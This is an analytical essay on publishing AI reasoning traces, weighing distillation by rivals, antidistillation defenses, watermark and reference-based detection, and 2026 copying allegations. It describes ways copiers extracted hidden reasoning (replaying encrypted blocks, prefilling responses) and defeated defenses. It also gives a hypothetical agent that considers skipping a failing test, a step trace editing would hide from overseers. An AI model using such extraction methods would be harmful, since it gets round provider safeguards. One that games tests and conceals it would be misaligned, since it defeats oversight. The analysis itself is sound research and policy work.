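The teacher had been doing defensive work, but ExploitBench measures an ability attackers would want. OpenAI concluded that large numbers of full traces could teach a student skills beyond the original tasks, even when those tasks were authorized. O'Shei identifies this transfer of dual-use skills, especially in offensive security, as OpenAI's justification for hiding the traces. A provider could accept losing some of its lead in mathematics and still object to publishing traces from security work.

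### Why do the results differ?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the researchers' different comparisons. OpenAI compared full traces with summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues compared them with rebuilt traces. When these critics of OpenAI gave a student model summaries directly, they also found that full traces were better, by roughly 5 points after reinforcement learning. Their result supports OpenAI's finding, even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that full traces are valuable.

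OpenAI's experiment therefore measures how much full traces add for a copier who uses summaries as they are. 日本時事新聞 mentions no student trained on rebuilt traces, which a more resourceful copier would use. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, rebuilding closed nearly two-thirds of the gap. If it did the same in OpenAI's experiment, full traces would add about 3 or 4 points instead of 8 to 10. This is a rough guess, because traces of security work may be much harder to rebuild than those of mathematics.

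A model rebuilds a mathematical trace by filling in the algebra between results that the summary already states. A security task may involve hours of reading code and forming theories that turn out to be wrong. A small model given only a summary would have to invent plausible wrong theories about a program it may not understand. Javaheri and colleagues think rebuilding would work for such tasks too, because an agent's many intermediate outputs reveal a lot about its reasoning, but they haven't tested this. Zhang and colleagues' programming results don't show whether it would work, since even R1's real traces lowered Llama's score.

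The length of the reasoning may explain more than the subject does. Javaheri and colleagues allowed their students at most 2,048 tokens per answer. OpenAI's student with full traces was behind on ExploitBench at about 16,000 tokens, and the large leads appeared at 520,000. The counts aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI weights its tokens, but the difference is very large. A student that learned from full traces how to sustain a long investigation could not have shown it in 2,048 tokens.

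Scale could work in the same direction. OpenAI had a frontier teacher and a student capable enough to score above 30% on both security tests, whereas a 3-billion-parameter student seems unable to benefit from a better teacher. OpenAI's light reinforcement learning may also have been too short to close the gap, though the evidence is mixed. The gap on ExploitBench grew during training, and in Javaheri and colleagues' experiment a second round reopened a gap that the first had closed.

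Length and the choice of comparison seem the most likely explanations, and scale seems almost as likely. Repeating OpenAI's test with a third student, trained on traces rebuilt from the same summaries, could distinguish between them. OpenAI says it will continue testing with other students and training methods.

The evidence so far suggests that full traces add little for short mathematical problems, where summaries and answers already contain most of the steps. They probably add something important for long programming and security tasks, but nobody has measured how much of it a copier could rebuild.

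### What does a trace cost?

Publication would also make copying cheaper. The starting point is the $720 that Panfilov and colleagues estimated for recovering 10,000 traces by replay. The cheap model had to read each trace and write it out again, so the copier paid for every token twice:

10,000 traces × 12,000 tokens = 120 million tokens

120 million tokens in, at $1 per million = $120

120 million tokens out, at $5 per million = $600

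This comes to 7.2 cents per trace, excluding the cost of generating the traces. The copier also has to pay for the expensive model to solve 10,000 problems, including the model's hidden reasoning. At $q per million output tokens, that adds $120q. Publication would remove the $720 but not the $120q.

The savings depend on the teacher's price. GPT-5.4 mini cost $4.50 per million output tokens when Zhang and colleagues used it. A frontier model might cost $25.

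| Cost of 10,000 traces | Teacher at $4.50 | Teacher at $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the traces | $540 | $3,000 |
| Recovering them by replay | $720 | $720 |
| Total in July 2026 | $1,260 | $3,720 |
| Total if the provider published them | $540 | $3,000 |
| Saving | 57% | 19% |

Publishing the reasoning would have saved copiers a smaller share of their total cost when the teacher model was better. Even the larger total is trivial for a company that trains its own models.

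The providers' patches have since made recovery much more expensive. According to 日本時事新聞, attempts in OpenAI's internal tests to extract the reasoning behind the question the model is currently answering succeeded 22.9% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.9% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At 0.9%, a copier would need about 111 attempts for each trace, or 1.1 million for 10,000 traces. If the model wrote 12,000 tokens of reasoning on every attempt, this would cost about $333,000 at the assumed price of $25 per million tokens. The cost could be lower if the model refused quickly, or higher if OpenAI closed the accounts first. Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks, so failed attempts on its models cost money.

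Extraction under the newest defenses would take 1.1 million suspicious requests and cost $333,000. A well-funded copier might still pay that, but sending so many requests without being stopped would be harder. If the reasoning were published in plain text, the same copier would need only 10,000 ordinary requests, costing $3,000.

Publishing the full reasoning would save much less for a copier who can rebuild it. Zhang and colleagues paid $173.28 to put 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini, then rebuilt the traces on their own computers. That bill already covered the hidden reasoning, so they would have paid about the same for published traces. Publication would have spared them only the work of training and running the rebuilding model. Javaheri and colleagues did not have to train one, and they describe the cost of expanding summaries as small compared with that of reinforcement learning.

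Even if providers published the traces, a copier would still have to choose useful questions, check the teacher's answers and use many accounts to collect traces on a large scale. OpenAI closes between several thousand and several tens of thousands of accounts a week for coordinated copying, according to 日本時事新聞. The largest cost is likely to be computing power. Javaheri and colleagues trained their small students on four graphics processors, but reinforcement learning on a model that could compete with Claude or GPT would need vastly more, and published traces would not make it cheaper.

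A copier interested in mathematics has little reason to extract the original traces, since rebuilt ones cost almost nothing extra and seem to work about as well. The originals may be worth paying for on long security or programming tasks, and publication would save the copier the most on these tasks.

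## Can published reasoning be made useless for copying?

A provider could alter the reasoning it publishes so that customers can still follow it but another model trained on it learns little. Researchers call this antidistillation. It is worth doing only if the original model's answers stay accurate and its reasoning stays readable, because otherwise it harms customers as well as copiers.

Providers already try to mislead copiers in other ways. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, showing that the API could silently add fake tool definitions to a session's instructions. Academic research has mostly focused on altering the reasoning itself.

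### Steering the model as it writes

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, April 2025) proposed the best-known method, which changes how the teacher model picks each token. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher more likely to draw tokens that make bad training material.

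The provider can't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called a proxy student. The method has four steps:

1. The provider measures the proxy's loss on a set of problems, such as school mathematics, and calculates which small change to the proxy's parameters would raise that loss fastest.
2. It saves a copy of the proxy with a step of size ε in that direction. The copy is slightly worse at the problems.
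3. Before the teacher writes each token, the provider runs both versions of the proxy on the text so far and gives every candidate token w a score:

 Δ(w) = [log p(w; worse copy) − log p(w; proxy)] / ε

4. The teacher then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

 exp[log p(w; teacher) / τ + λ · Δ(w)]

The temperature τ controls how randomly the teacher samples tokens, and λ controls the strength of the defense. A positive score means that the worse copy gives the token a higher probability than the proxy does. Training the proxy to write that token would move its parameters toward those of the worse copy, so its loss on the problems would rise. The provider could check this directly by training the proxy on each candidate token and measuring the loss, but it would have to repeat this for the whole vocabulary at every position in the trace. The score approximates the result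 with two runs of a small model.

As an invented example, suppose a teacher has written "Half of 100 is" and has a 60% chance of continuing with "50" and a 40% chance of continuing with "let me calculate". If τ is 1 and the term λ · Δ is 0 for "50" and 1 for "let", the weights become 0.6 and 0.4 · e, or about 1.09. The teacher now writes "let" 64% of the time. One such choice does no harm, but a trace contains hundreds of them, and a high λ can make the teacher write nonsense.

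Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student, which tested the defense on a student it was not built for. After training on the traces, the student did worse than before, while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Raising the temperature also made the traces harmful to the student, but only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

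This was a promising result in 2025, although 70% was already a large sacrifice. Libon and colleagues describe the tradeoff as roughly a 40% loss of accuracy for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher.

### Editing the finished trace

Antidistillation sampling alters the reasoning as the model writes it, which lowers the model's accuracy because it has to work from the altered text. A provider can avoid this by letting the model finish normally and editing the reasoning before sending it. The answer stays the same, but the reader no longer sees the original reasoning that led to it.

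In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite each trace. To search for the most damaging rewriting instruction, they had one model propose instructions, trained proxy students on the resulting traces, and gave the students' scores to the model so it could propose better instructions.

The results look much stronger than those of antidistillation sampling. On the GSM8K word problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 57.7% after training on the original traces and 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones. The largest drop for any student was 61.3 points. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH, a set of competition problems, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

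However, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had released. The median length had fallen from 240 words to 2, and 71.7% of the traces had five words or fewer. In a separate test, the same Llama model scored 3.4% after Allouah and colleagues trained it on questions and bare answers. The rewriting therefore seems to have protected the reasoning mostly by withholding it, which a provider can do without publishing anything.

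*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, April 2026) introduced TraceGuard, which removes much less. It relies on earlier research which found that a few sentences in a trace have an outsized influence on the final answer. These "thought anchors" mostly set out a plan, express doubt or change the direction of the reasoning. Finding them precisely takes a lot of computation, so TraceGuard deletes sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alright", up to a chosen limit.

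Hartman and colleagues wanted few edits because a copier who notices a defense can work around it. They proved that if a provider adds random noise of variance σ² to the model's token scores at k places in a trace, the expected statistical divergence from the normal output is at most kσ²/2, so halving the number of altered places halves this limit. They derived a similar result for deleting tokens at random, but not for deleting whole sentences, as TraceGuard does.

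The table compares TraceGuard with antidistillation sampling on MATH, using the same 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter Llama student. Scores are in percent.

| Defense | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 20.9 |
| Antidistillation sampling, weakest setting | 60.0 | 16.2 |
| Antidistillation sampling, middle setting | 53.7 | 15.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest setting | 46.9 | 14.3 |
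| TraceGuard, up to 10 sentences deleted | 66.9 | 18.3 |
| TraceGuard, up to 20 | 66.9 | 16.9 |
| TraceGuard, up to 50 | 66.9 | 15.8 |

By design, TraceGuard doesn't change the teacher's accuracy. Its strongest setting lowers the student's score from 20.9% to 15.8%, about as much as the milder settings of antidistillation sampling, but it removes 35% of the text and the student still learns from the traces. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same setting cut the student's score from 49.2% to 38.2%. The method doesn't protect the traces of a teacher that rarely writes "Wait" or "Hmm".

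### Copiers who adapt

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against a copier who asks each question once and trains on every response unedited. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment, but used a simple program to delete the long repetitions that the defended traces often contain. This alone made the traces useful enough that the student performed better than it had before training, at every setting that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy.

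Libon and colleagues then let the copier ask again whenever an answer was wrong, which is easy in school mathematics because the correct answers are available. With twice as many requests as questions, the student model almost matched one trained on undefended traces at the three weakest of the defense's five settings. Stronger settings required more retries, but customers who need correct answers would also have to retry, so a provider that degrades its model this much can't easily treat repeated questions as a sign of copying.

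When the copier could also write the first word of each response, the student gained about 5 more points and nearly caught up at all five settings. Anthropic's recent models no longer allow this, but DeepSeek's API does.

Allouah and colleagues gave their copier no extra requests. Their student gives more weight to the traces that help it most:

weight of a trace ∝ exp(η · v)

Here v measures how far a small training step on the trace would lower the student's loss on a separate set of problems, and η controls how selective the student is. Antidistillation sampling uses essentially the same calculation for the opposite purpose. The copier has an advantage because it can use the real student, while the provider has to estimate with a proxy.

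The study also introduced a cheaper defense, Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model:

p(w) ∝ p(w; teacher)^(1−γ) · p(w; small model)^γ

A larger γ makes the teacher less likely to write text that only a strong model would produce. The table shows the percent accuracy of a passive student, which treats all traces alike, and an adaptive student, which weights them. The last column shows how long the teacher took to write its traces, relative to the time the undefended teacher took.

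| Test and defense | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | about 57 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6 |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3 |

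On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling appears to lower a passive copier's accuracy by 23 points, but it lowers an adaptive copier's by only 5, the same as the teacher's. A provider using it would triple its generation time and reduce accuracy as much for its customers as for adaptive copiers. Product-of-Experts does slightly better, lowering the student's accuracy by 7 points and the teacher's by 6. A real copier could combine weighting with the retries and clean-up that Libon and colleagues tested, so these figures probably overstate how well both defenses work.

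The strength setting, λ, can also stop working when the proxy changes. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a smaller proxy from the same model family and left λ unchanged, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. They had to find a new value before the teacher was usable again.

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage to the student lasts through reinforcement learning. They used antidistillation sampling at three levels, which cut the teacher's relative performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. A teacher that normally solved 80% of problems would solve 72%, 56% or 11%. All three levels hurt the student immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder levels performed almost as well as a student trained on clean traces, and better than one that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the 86% level, which made the teacher too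 weak to sell.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because its student model gained little from clean traces. The student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, averaged 41.6% on three mathematics tests after clean distillation and reinforcement learning, and 40.3% after reinforcement learning alone. That left only 1.3 points of benefit for the altered traces to remove. A student that gains more from clean traces might lose more when they are altered. Even so, the result agrees with those of Libon and Allouah, whose student models benefited substantially from clean traces.

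All three groups mainly tested antidistillation sampling, and other defenses may hold up better. Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing their rewritten traces made the student even worse, though a paraphrase can hardly restore reasoning the rewriting deleted. The method in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) disrupts the style of the traces, and paraphrasing whole paragraphs did not repair those either. But a serious copier could go further than a paraphrasing program, which keeps most of the text it receives, and have a language model write a new solution from whatever the trace still contains, as copiers can already do with summaries.

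Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any general defense of this kind can work. If the published text keeps the information in the original trace, a copier can rebuild something good enough to learn from, and removing that information takes it away from customers too. For example, a researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a copier who wants to improve a model's proofs. The argument isn't conclusive, since customers and copiers might need somewhat different things from a trace. TraceGuard is an attempt to exploit such a difference, but it lowers the copier's score on MATH by only a few points.

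Libon and colleagues warn that a weak defense can be worse than none if a provider relies on it. If a company published its reasoning traces because the defense had worked in a test on passive student models, it could not take them back when better copiers appeared.

### Tracing a student back to its teacher

A provider could also leave the traces useful and try to identify the models that learn from them. Ma and colleagues do this with a watermark, a hidden mark that a student picks up in training. They insert an arbitrary statement, in the form "trigger = target", into 10% of the traces. Later, the provider gives a suspect model the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target.

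With 20 test questions, this method identified 99% to 100% of distilled students, depending on the model. It wrongly flagged a model that had not been trained on the marked traces in at most 2% of trials. With five questions, it still identified two of the three student models almost every time, but the third only 55% of the time. Filtering or paraphrasing the traces did not remove the mark, and both lowered the student's accuracy.

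The tests assume that the copier doesn't know the watermark. It may be hard to keep secret in published reasoning, because a copier with 10,000 traces would have about 1,000 copies of the same odd statement. Honest customers would also see that statement in one trace out of ten.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, need no watermark. They compare a suspect model S with an earlier version of itself, R, which ideally had no contact with the teacher. For each possible teacher, they collect some of its responses and calculate

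score = loss of R on the responses − loss of S on the responses

A high score means that the newer version predicts this teacher's writing much better than the old one did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss on teacher A's responses fell from 1.20 to 0.90 between versions, while the loss on teacher B's fell from 1.10 to 1.05. The scores are 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, so A is more likely to be the teacher. The comparison with R matters because some teachers write text that is easy for every model to predict.

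In controlled tests with four possible teachers, the method picked the right one for all 19 students. Using the suspect model's loss alone, without R, the researchers were right 29% of the time when the teacher was a Llama model and never when it was Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When they applied the method to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the best match was DeepSeek-R1.

One candidate always has the highest score, so the best match may still be innocent. Rawat and colleagues therefore accuse a model only if the same candidate scores highest on two separate sets of questions and leads the runner-up by a fixed margin on both. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) likewise names no teacher when the evidence doesn't single one out.

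This kind of test could help with disputes such as the one over Moonshot, in which OpenAI published no technical evidence. Anyone can measure the loss of an open-weight model, so outsiders could repeat the comparison if they had an earlier version and enough of the teacher's responses. The comparison would be much harder with a closed model that doesn't reveal its token probabilities.

Rawat and colleagues tested student models that learned from a single teacher in the last stage of their training. Their results don't cover a copier who mixes several teachers or finishes with reinforcement learning. Later training can also weaken watermarks.

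Even a correct match shows only that the student learned from text resembling the teacher's. The developer might have trained on outputs from another company's model that was a copy of the teacher, or on logs that strangers had posted online. Publishing full reasoning would put many more such logs online, so a match would be weaker evidence that the developer had broken the provider's terms. The provider would still need account records to show who collected the traces.

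*Watermark Basins* (2026) notes that detection happens after the copying and doesn't change the copied model. If that model is open-weight, people will already have downloaded it by then. Detection can deter a company that fears a lawsuit or the loss of customers, but it will have less effect on a developer whose government defends distillation, as China's does.

### What honest readers lose

Text that misleads a student model can also mislead a person checking the teacher model. Savani and colleagues print a trace about a painter's monthly sales, produced at a setting where the teacher solved about 71% of its problems. In the trace, the teacher repeats the word "fiber", declines to help with sales calculations and offers to provide a kind of request that programs send each other. In the visible answer, it then works out the correct total, $1,200, step by step. A customer would learn nothing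 from the trace about how the model reached that total, and a copier could still train on the answer.

Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how easily a reader could check each trace, from 1 to 5. Product-of-Experts traces were rated higher than those from antidistillation sampling and stayed closer to the undefended teacher. A human rater who scored 30 of the traces differed from Claude by 0.4 points on average. Readability is therefore a matter of degree, but a trace can be easy to follow and still leave out what a checker needs.

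TraceGuard has this problem. Hartman and colleagues consider sentences of doubt and replanning safe to delete because they add nothing to the content of the solution. For someone checking an agent, those sentences may be the most important ones in the trace. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's payment page writes, "The double-charge test fails. Hmm, I could skip it and the rest would pass. The page loads now." TraceGuard would delete the middle sentence. The shop's developer would read about a failing test and then a working page, with no sign that the agent had considered skipping the test.

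Rewriting can also hide mistakes. When the rewriting model corrects the teacher's errors, the customer gets a better answer, along with reasoning that the teacher never produced. A researcher looking for the teacher's weaknesses would be studying the rewriting model instead. Only the provider could still monitor the original trace, even though independent checks by outsiders were one of the main reasons to publish.

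Editing also brings back the security problem that publication was supposed to solve. If the developer's program sends back the edited version, the model has to continue its task without the missing steps. To let the model continue from the original, the provider has to store that text or send it to the developer in an encrypted block, which again gives copiers a hidden trace to steal. Antidistillation sampling avoids this because the model uses the same trace that is published, but the model then has to keep reasoning from the damaged text.

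## Which competitors would gain, and by how much?

Methods for making reasoning traces less useful for training are weak, so a provider that published its reasoning would give rivals material they could train on. Chinese companies have most visibly sought such material, and most of them release open-weight models. Several already collect closed models' output on a very large scale, so their gain would depend on how much published traces improved their models beyond what that output already allows.

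### The allegations of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each described campaigns to copy their models. Anthropic gave the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes a share of them to each of three companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought |
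|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grades for other answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write step-by-step reasoning to go with finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning traces. Anthropic reports no attempt to obtain reasoning by MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges.

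Much of the copying therefore didn't depend on hidden reasoning. In a June 2026 paper also called *Adversarial Distillation*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four ways to use a rival's model. A copier can extract the model's reasoning, or have the model write training examples, clean other training data, or grade the student model's answers during reinforcement learning. Published traces would directly help only with extracting reasoning.

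Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning. It did not name the company responsible. In a letter to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs from American models "for distillation in programmatic ways". OpenAI also accused them of getting around its access restrictions through third-party services that disguised where the requests came from.

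None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had replied publicly when the news site TechInformed covered the story. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington rejected the accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property.

### What the providers could see

Anthropic could see the requests, accounts, payment methods and timing. For example, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

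Anthropic inferred who was behind the accounts from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says this data led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If accurate, this is fairly strong evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the data, so outsiders can't check it.

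No provider could see what happened to the answers afterwards. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that these companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it gave no measurement of this in its February account.

The number of exchanges also doesn't reliably indicate their value. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to train R1 to imitate worked examples. CNAS argues that even divided among three companies, the copied material exceeds that amount by orders of magnitude.

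The comparison fails for DeepSeek itself. If exchanges were equally long on average across companies, DeepSeek's share was only about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset, while MiniMax's was roughly 120 to 310 billion. The total is therefore almost useless for judging any one company's gain. DeepSeek's small share doesn't mean it gained little, because a company can learn a lot from a small, well-chosen set, as s1 did from 1,000 examples.

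### Larger campaigns, aimed at reasoning

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies of further copying and gives the number of exchanges for five of them. The last column below shows that number divided by the length of the period, assuming each campaign ran throughout.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
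| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect the data that passed through it.

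By then, hidden reasoning was a much more prominent target. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning and used the results to help train three generations of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered reasoning text by replaying encrypted blocks in new sessions, exploiting the flaw that Panfilov and colleagues were studying at about the same time. In ten days, Zhipu ran 770,609 exchanges through a process that cleaned up captured reasoning for training.

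If Anthropic is right, its most determined rivals obtained hidden reasoning traces in the first half of 2026. Publishing the traces then would mainly have saved those companies trouble. It would make more difference now, because the patches have closed the easiest route to them.

The September account also contains evidence that obstacles work. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning, and the vast majority failed. It then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Zhipu wanted to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because of its safeguards. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they considered less well protected.

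Copiers evidently go where the material is easiest to get. If one provider published its reasoning while its competitors kept theirs hidden, it would therefore attract more copiers and suffer most of the harm from a policy that benefited readers everywhere.

An earlier letter from Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to a news report carried by Euronext. In September, China's commerce ministry defended distillation, saying that American developers use it too and accusing Washington of a double standard, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times. Beijing had gone further in July, when it accused the United States of distilling Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US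 tech rivalry escalates* (2026).

American companies learn from each other's models and from Chinese ones. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. He also quotes Elon Musk's testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly," after saying that AI companies generally distill one another.

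### Does Kimi K3 write like Claude?

Account records can show that a company collected reasoning, but not that a finished model learned from it. Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of such learning in Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The researchers recovered Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning traces on a set of problems. They placed the first 1% of each trace at the start of K3's reasoning and let K3 write the rest, including the answer. They then measured the word overlap between K3's answer and Claude's answer to the same problem. On science problems, the overlap was 0.160 without Claude's opening and 0.305 with it. The overlap barely changed for a control model given the same openings.

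The control is needed because language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so any model might produce a Claude-like answer after a Claude-like opening. K3's stronger response suggests that it had somehow learned what Claude usually writes after such an opening.

The problem in one example involved four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities. On its own, K3 reasoned in clipped fragments and began its answer with a plain paragraph. The researchers then supplied one sentence from Claude's trace that only restated the problem. K3 continued in fuller sentences, and its answer had the same heading as Claude's, "Setting Up the Problem", and an almost identical first sentence. The supplied sentence seems to have brought out a habit that K3 doesn't normally show.

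Panfilov and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and do not treat it as proof of distillation. Like other tests of a model's origins, it cannot rule out that K3 picked up the style indirectly, from Claude's visible answers or from another model that had copied Claude. K3 may also be better than the control model at picking up a style from a few words.

Further controls could narrow down the explanation. If openings from GPT or Gemini traces shifted K3's output toward those models' output just as strongly, the effect would look like general imitation. If openings from Claude traces barely changed an earlier Kimi model's output, K3 must have acquired the tendency after that model. Neither test would measure how much K3 gained in ability, since a model can copy a heading without learning to solve the problem under it.

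### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

People who see distillation as a strategic threat point mainly to how much effort companies put into it. CNAS argues that for capable firms in a ruthless market, copying on this scale without a return would be "a remarkable strategic error." It adds that some Chinese researchers have spoken of the industry's reliance on shortcuts, and that China has few companies like those that supply American developers with expert-written training data.

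Copying would also help with China's main weakness, computing power. Just Security cites an October 2025 estimate that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. When a Chinese company has Claude generate its training data, American chips do that work, which frees the company's own chips for other uses. Other Chinese developers can then learn from the resulting open-weight model without using Claude themselves.

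American security agencies make the strongest claim. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as CyberScoop reported.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, is much less sure. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. It supplies part of the data for a training process that also needs chips, other data, good algorithms and people who know how to combine them. She warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come solely from theft, because Chinese scientists are "genuinely innovative".

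CNAS explains that nobody can measure how much copying helped without training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles, but either copying or a decision to concentrate on skills that customers pay for would produce that pattern. The public evidence therefore doesn't justify the agencies' use of the word "core".

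Some better evidence appeared in November, when safeguards against distillation and new American limits on overseas computing began to affect Chinese companies at the same time. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, that month but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on the safeguards becoming more effective, and said the computing limits could push the release into 2027. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

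These accounts are anonymous, and a company running late may prefer to blame American restrictions. If they are accurate, losing access to copied data contributes to a delay, but losing computing power could delay each model by six months or more. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, the company's own research is making up for some of what it lacks.

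### A rough estimate of the gain

Published traces might help competitors close a gap that is already small. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. After K3 came out in July 2026, the German broadcaster DW described China as only a few months behind. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so open models trail closed ones by roughly the same amount.

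Publishing full reasoning could not completely close the gap between a provider and its copiers. A copier has to wait for the provider to release a model, then collect its reasoning traces, train a new model on them and test it. By then the provider is usually well into developing its next model.

How much of the remaining time the traces would save depends on the task and the copier. For a well-equipped company that can neither extract reasoning nor rebuild it well from summaries, publication might save weeks, or perhaps a month or two, on long programming and security work. This is a guess, since nobody has measured the effect on a model of competitive size.

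Small developers and universities would gain more relative to what they have now. They rarely run networks of fake accounts to collect traces, and a few thousand good traces can noticeably improve a small model. But they lack the computing power to build a rival to Claude or GPT from those traces, so they pose little threat to providers.

Copying may also hold the copiers back. Lambert cites a suggestion by the investor and writer Kevin Xu that Chinese companies relying on American models will never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. On this view, cutting them off might give the United States a short-term advantage but a stronger competitor later, while publishing the reasoning would keep them dependent. Even if Xu is right about who eventually leads, a provider could still lose customers to a cheaper model that is nearly as good.

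### Abilities without safeguards

CNAS and Just Security share the providers' objection that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Copiers select answers that are useful for training, which refusals are not, so the student model is trained on few of them. Anthropic says its experiments found that a distilled model can make progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It has not published the figures, but OpenAI's experiment with security traces suggests the same.

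Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems based on DeepSeek's models. If the models improve, those systems can too.

However, anyone who has an open-weight model's parameters can train its safeguards away, even if its developer did all its own research. Published traces would therefore add to the risk mainly by helping open-weight models reach a given level of ability sooner. The added risk, like the commercial loss, depends on how many weeks or months sooner, which is uncertain. It is highest for skills such as finding software vulnerabilities, where defenders could otherwise have used that time to make repairs.

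### What rivals could learn by reading

A competitor's engineers could also learn from reading the traces. Panfilov and colleagues note that a trace can expose a model's methods and hints of how its developer trained it. An engineer might notice that a rival's model always tries a quick test before a slow one, or that it checks its work in a way that suggests a particular reward during training. Toner notes that the most valuable training secrets often fit into a few sentences, and that companies already lose them when researchers change jobs.

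This kind of learning takes a few hundred traces, too few for any system that looks for mass copying to detect. It also favors different competitors, namely companies with large research teams and plenty of computing power, above all OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI themselves. Each would probably learn something from the others' reasoning, and a provider that published alone would give away hints without receiving any.

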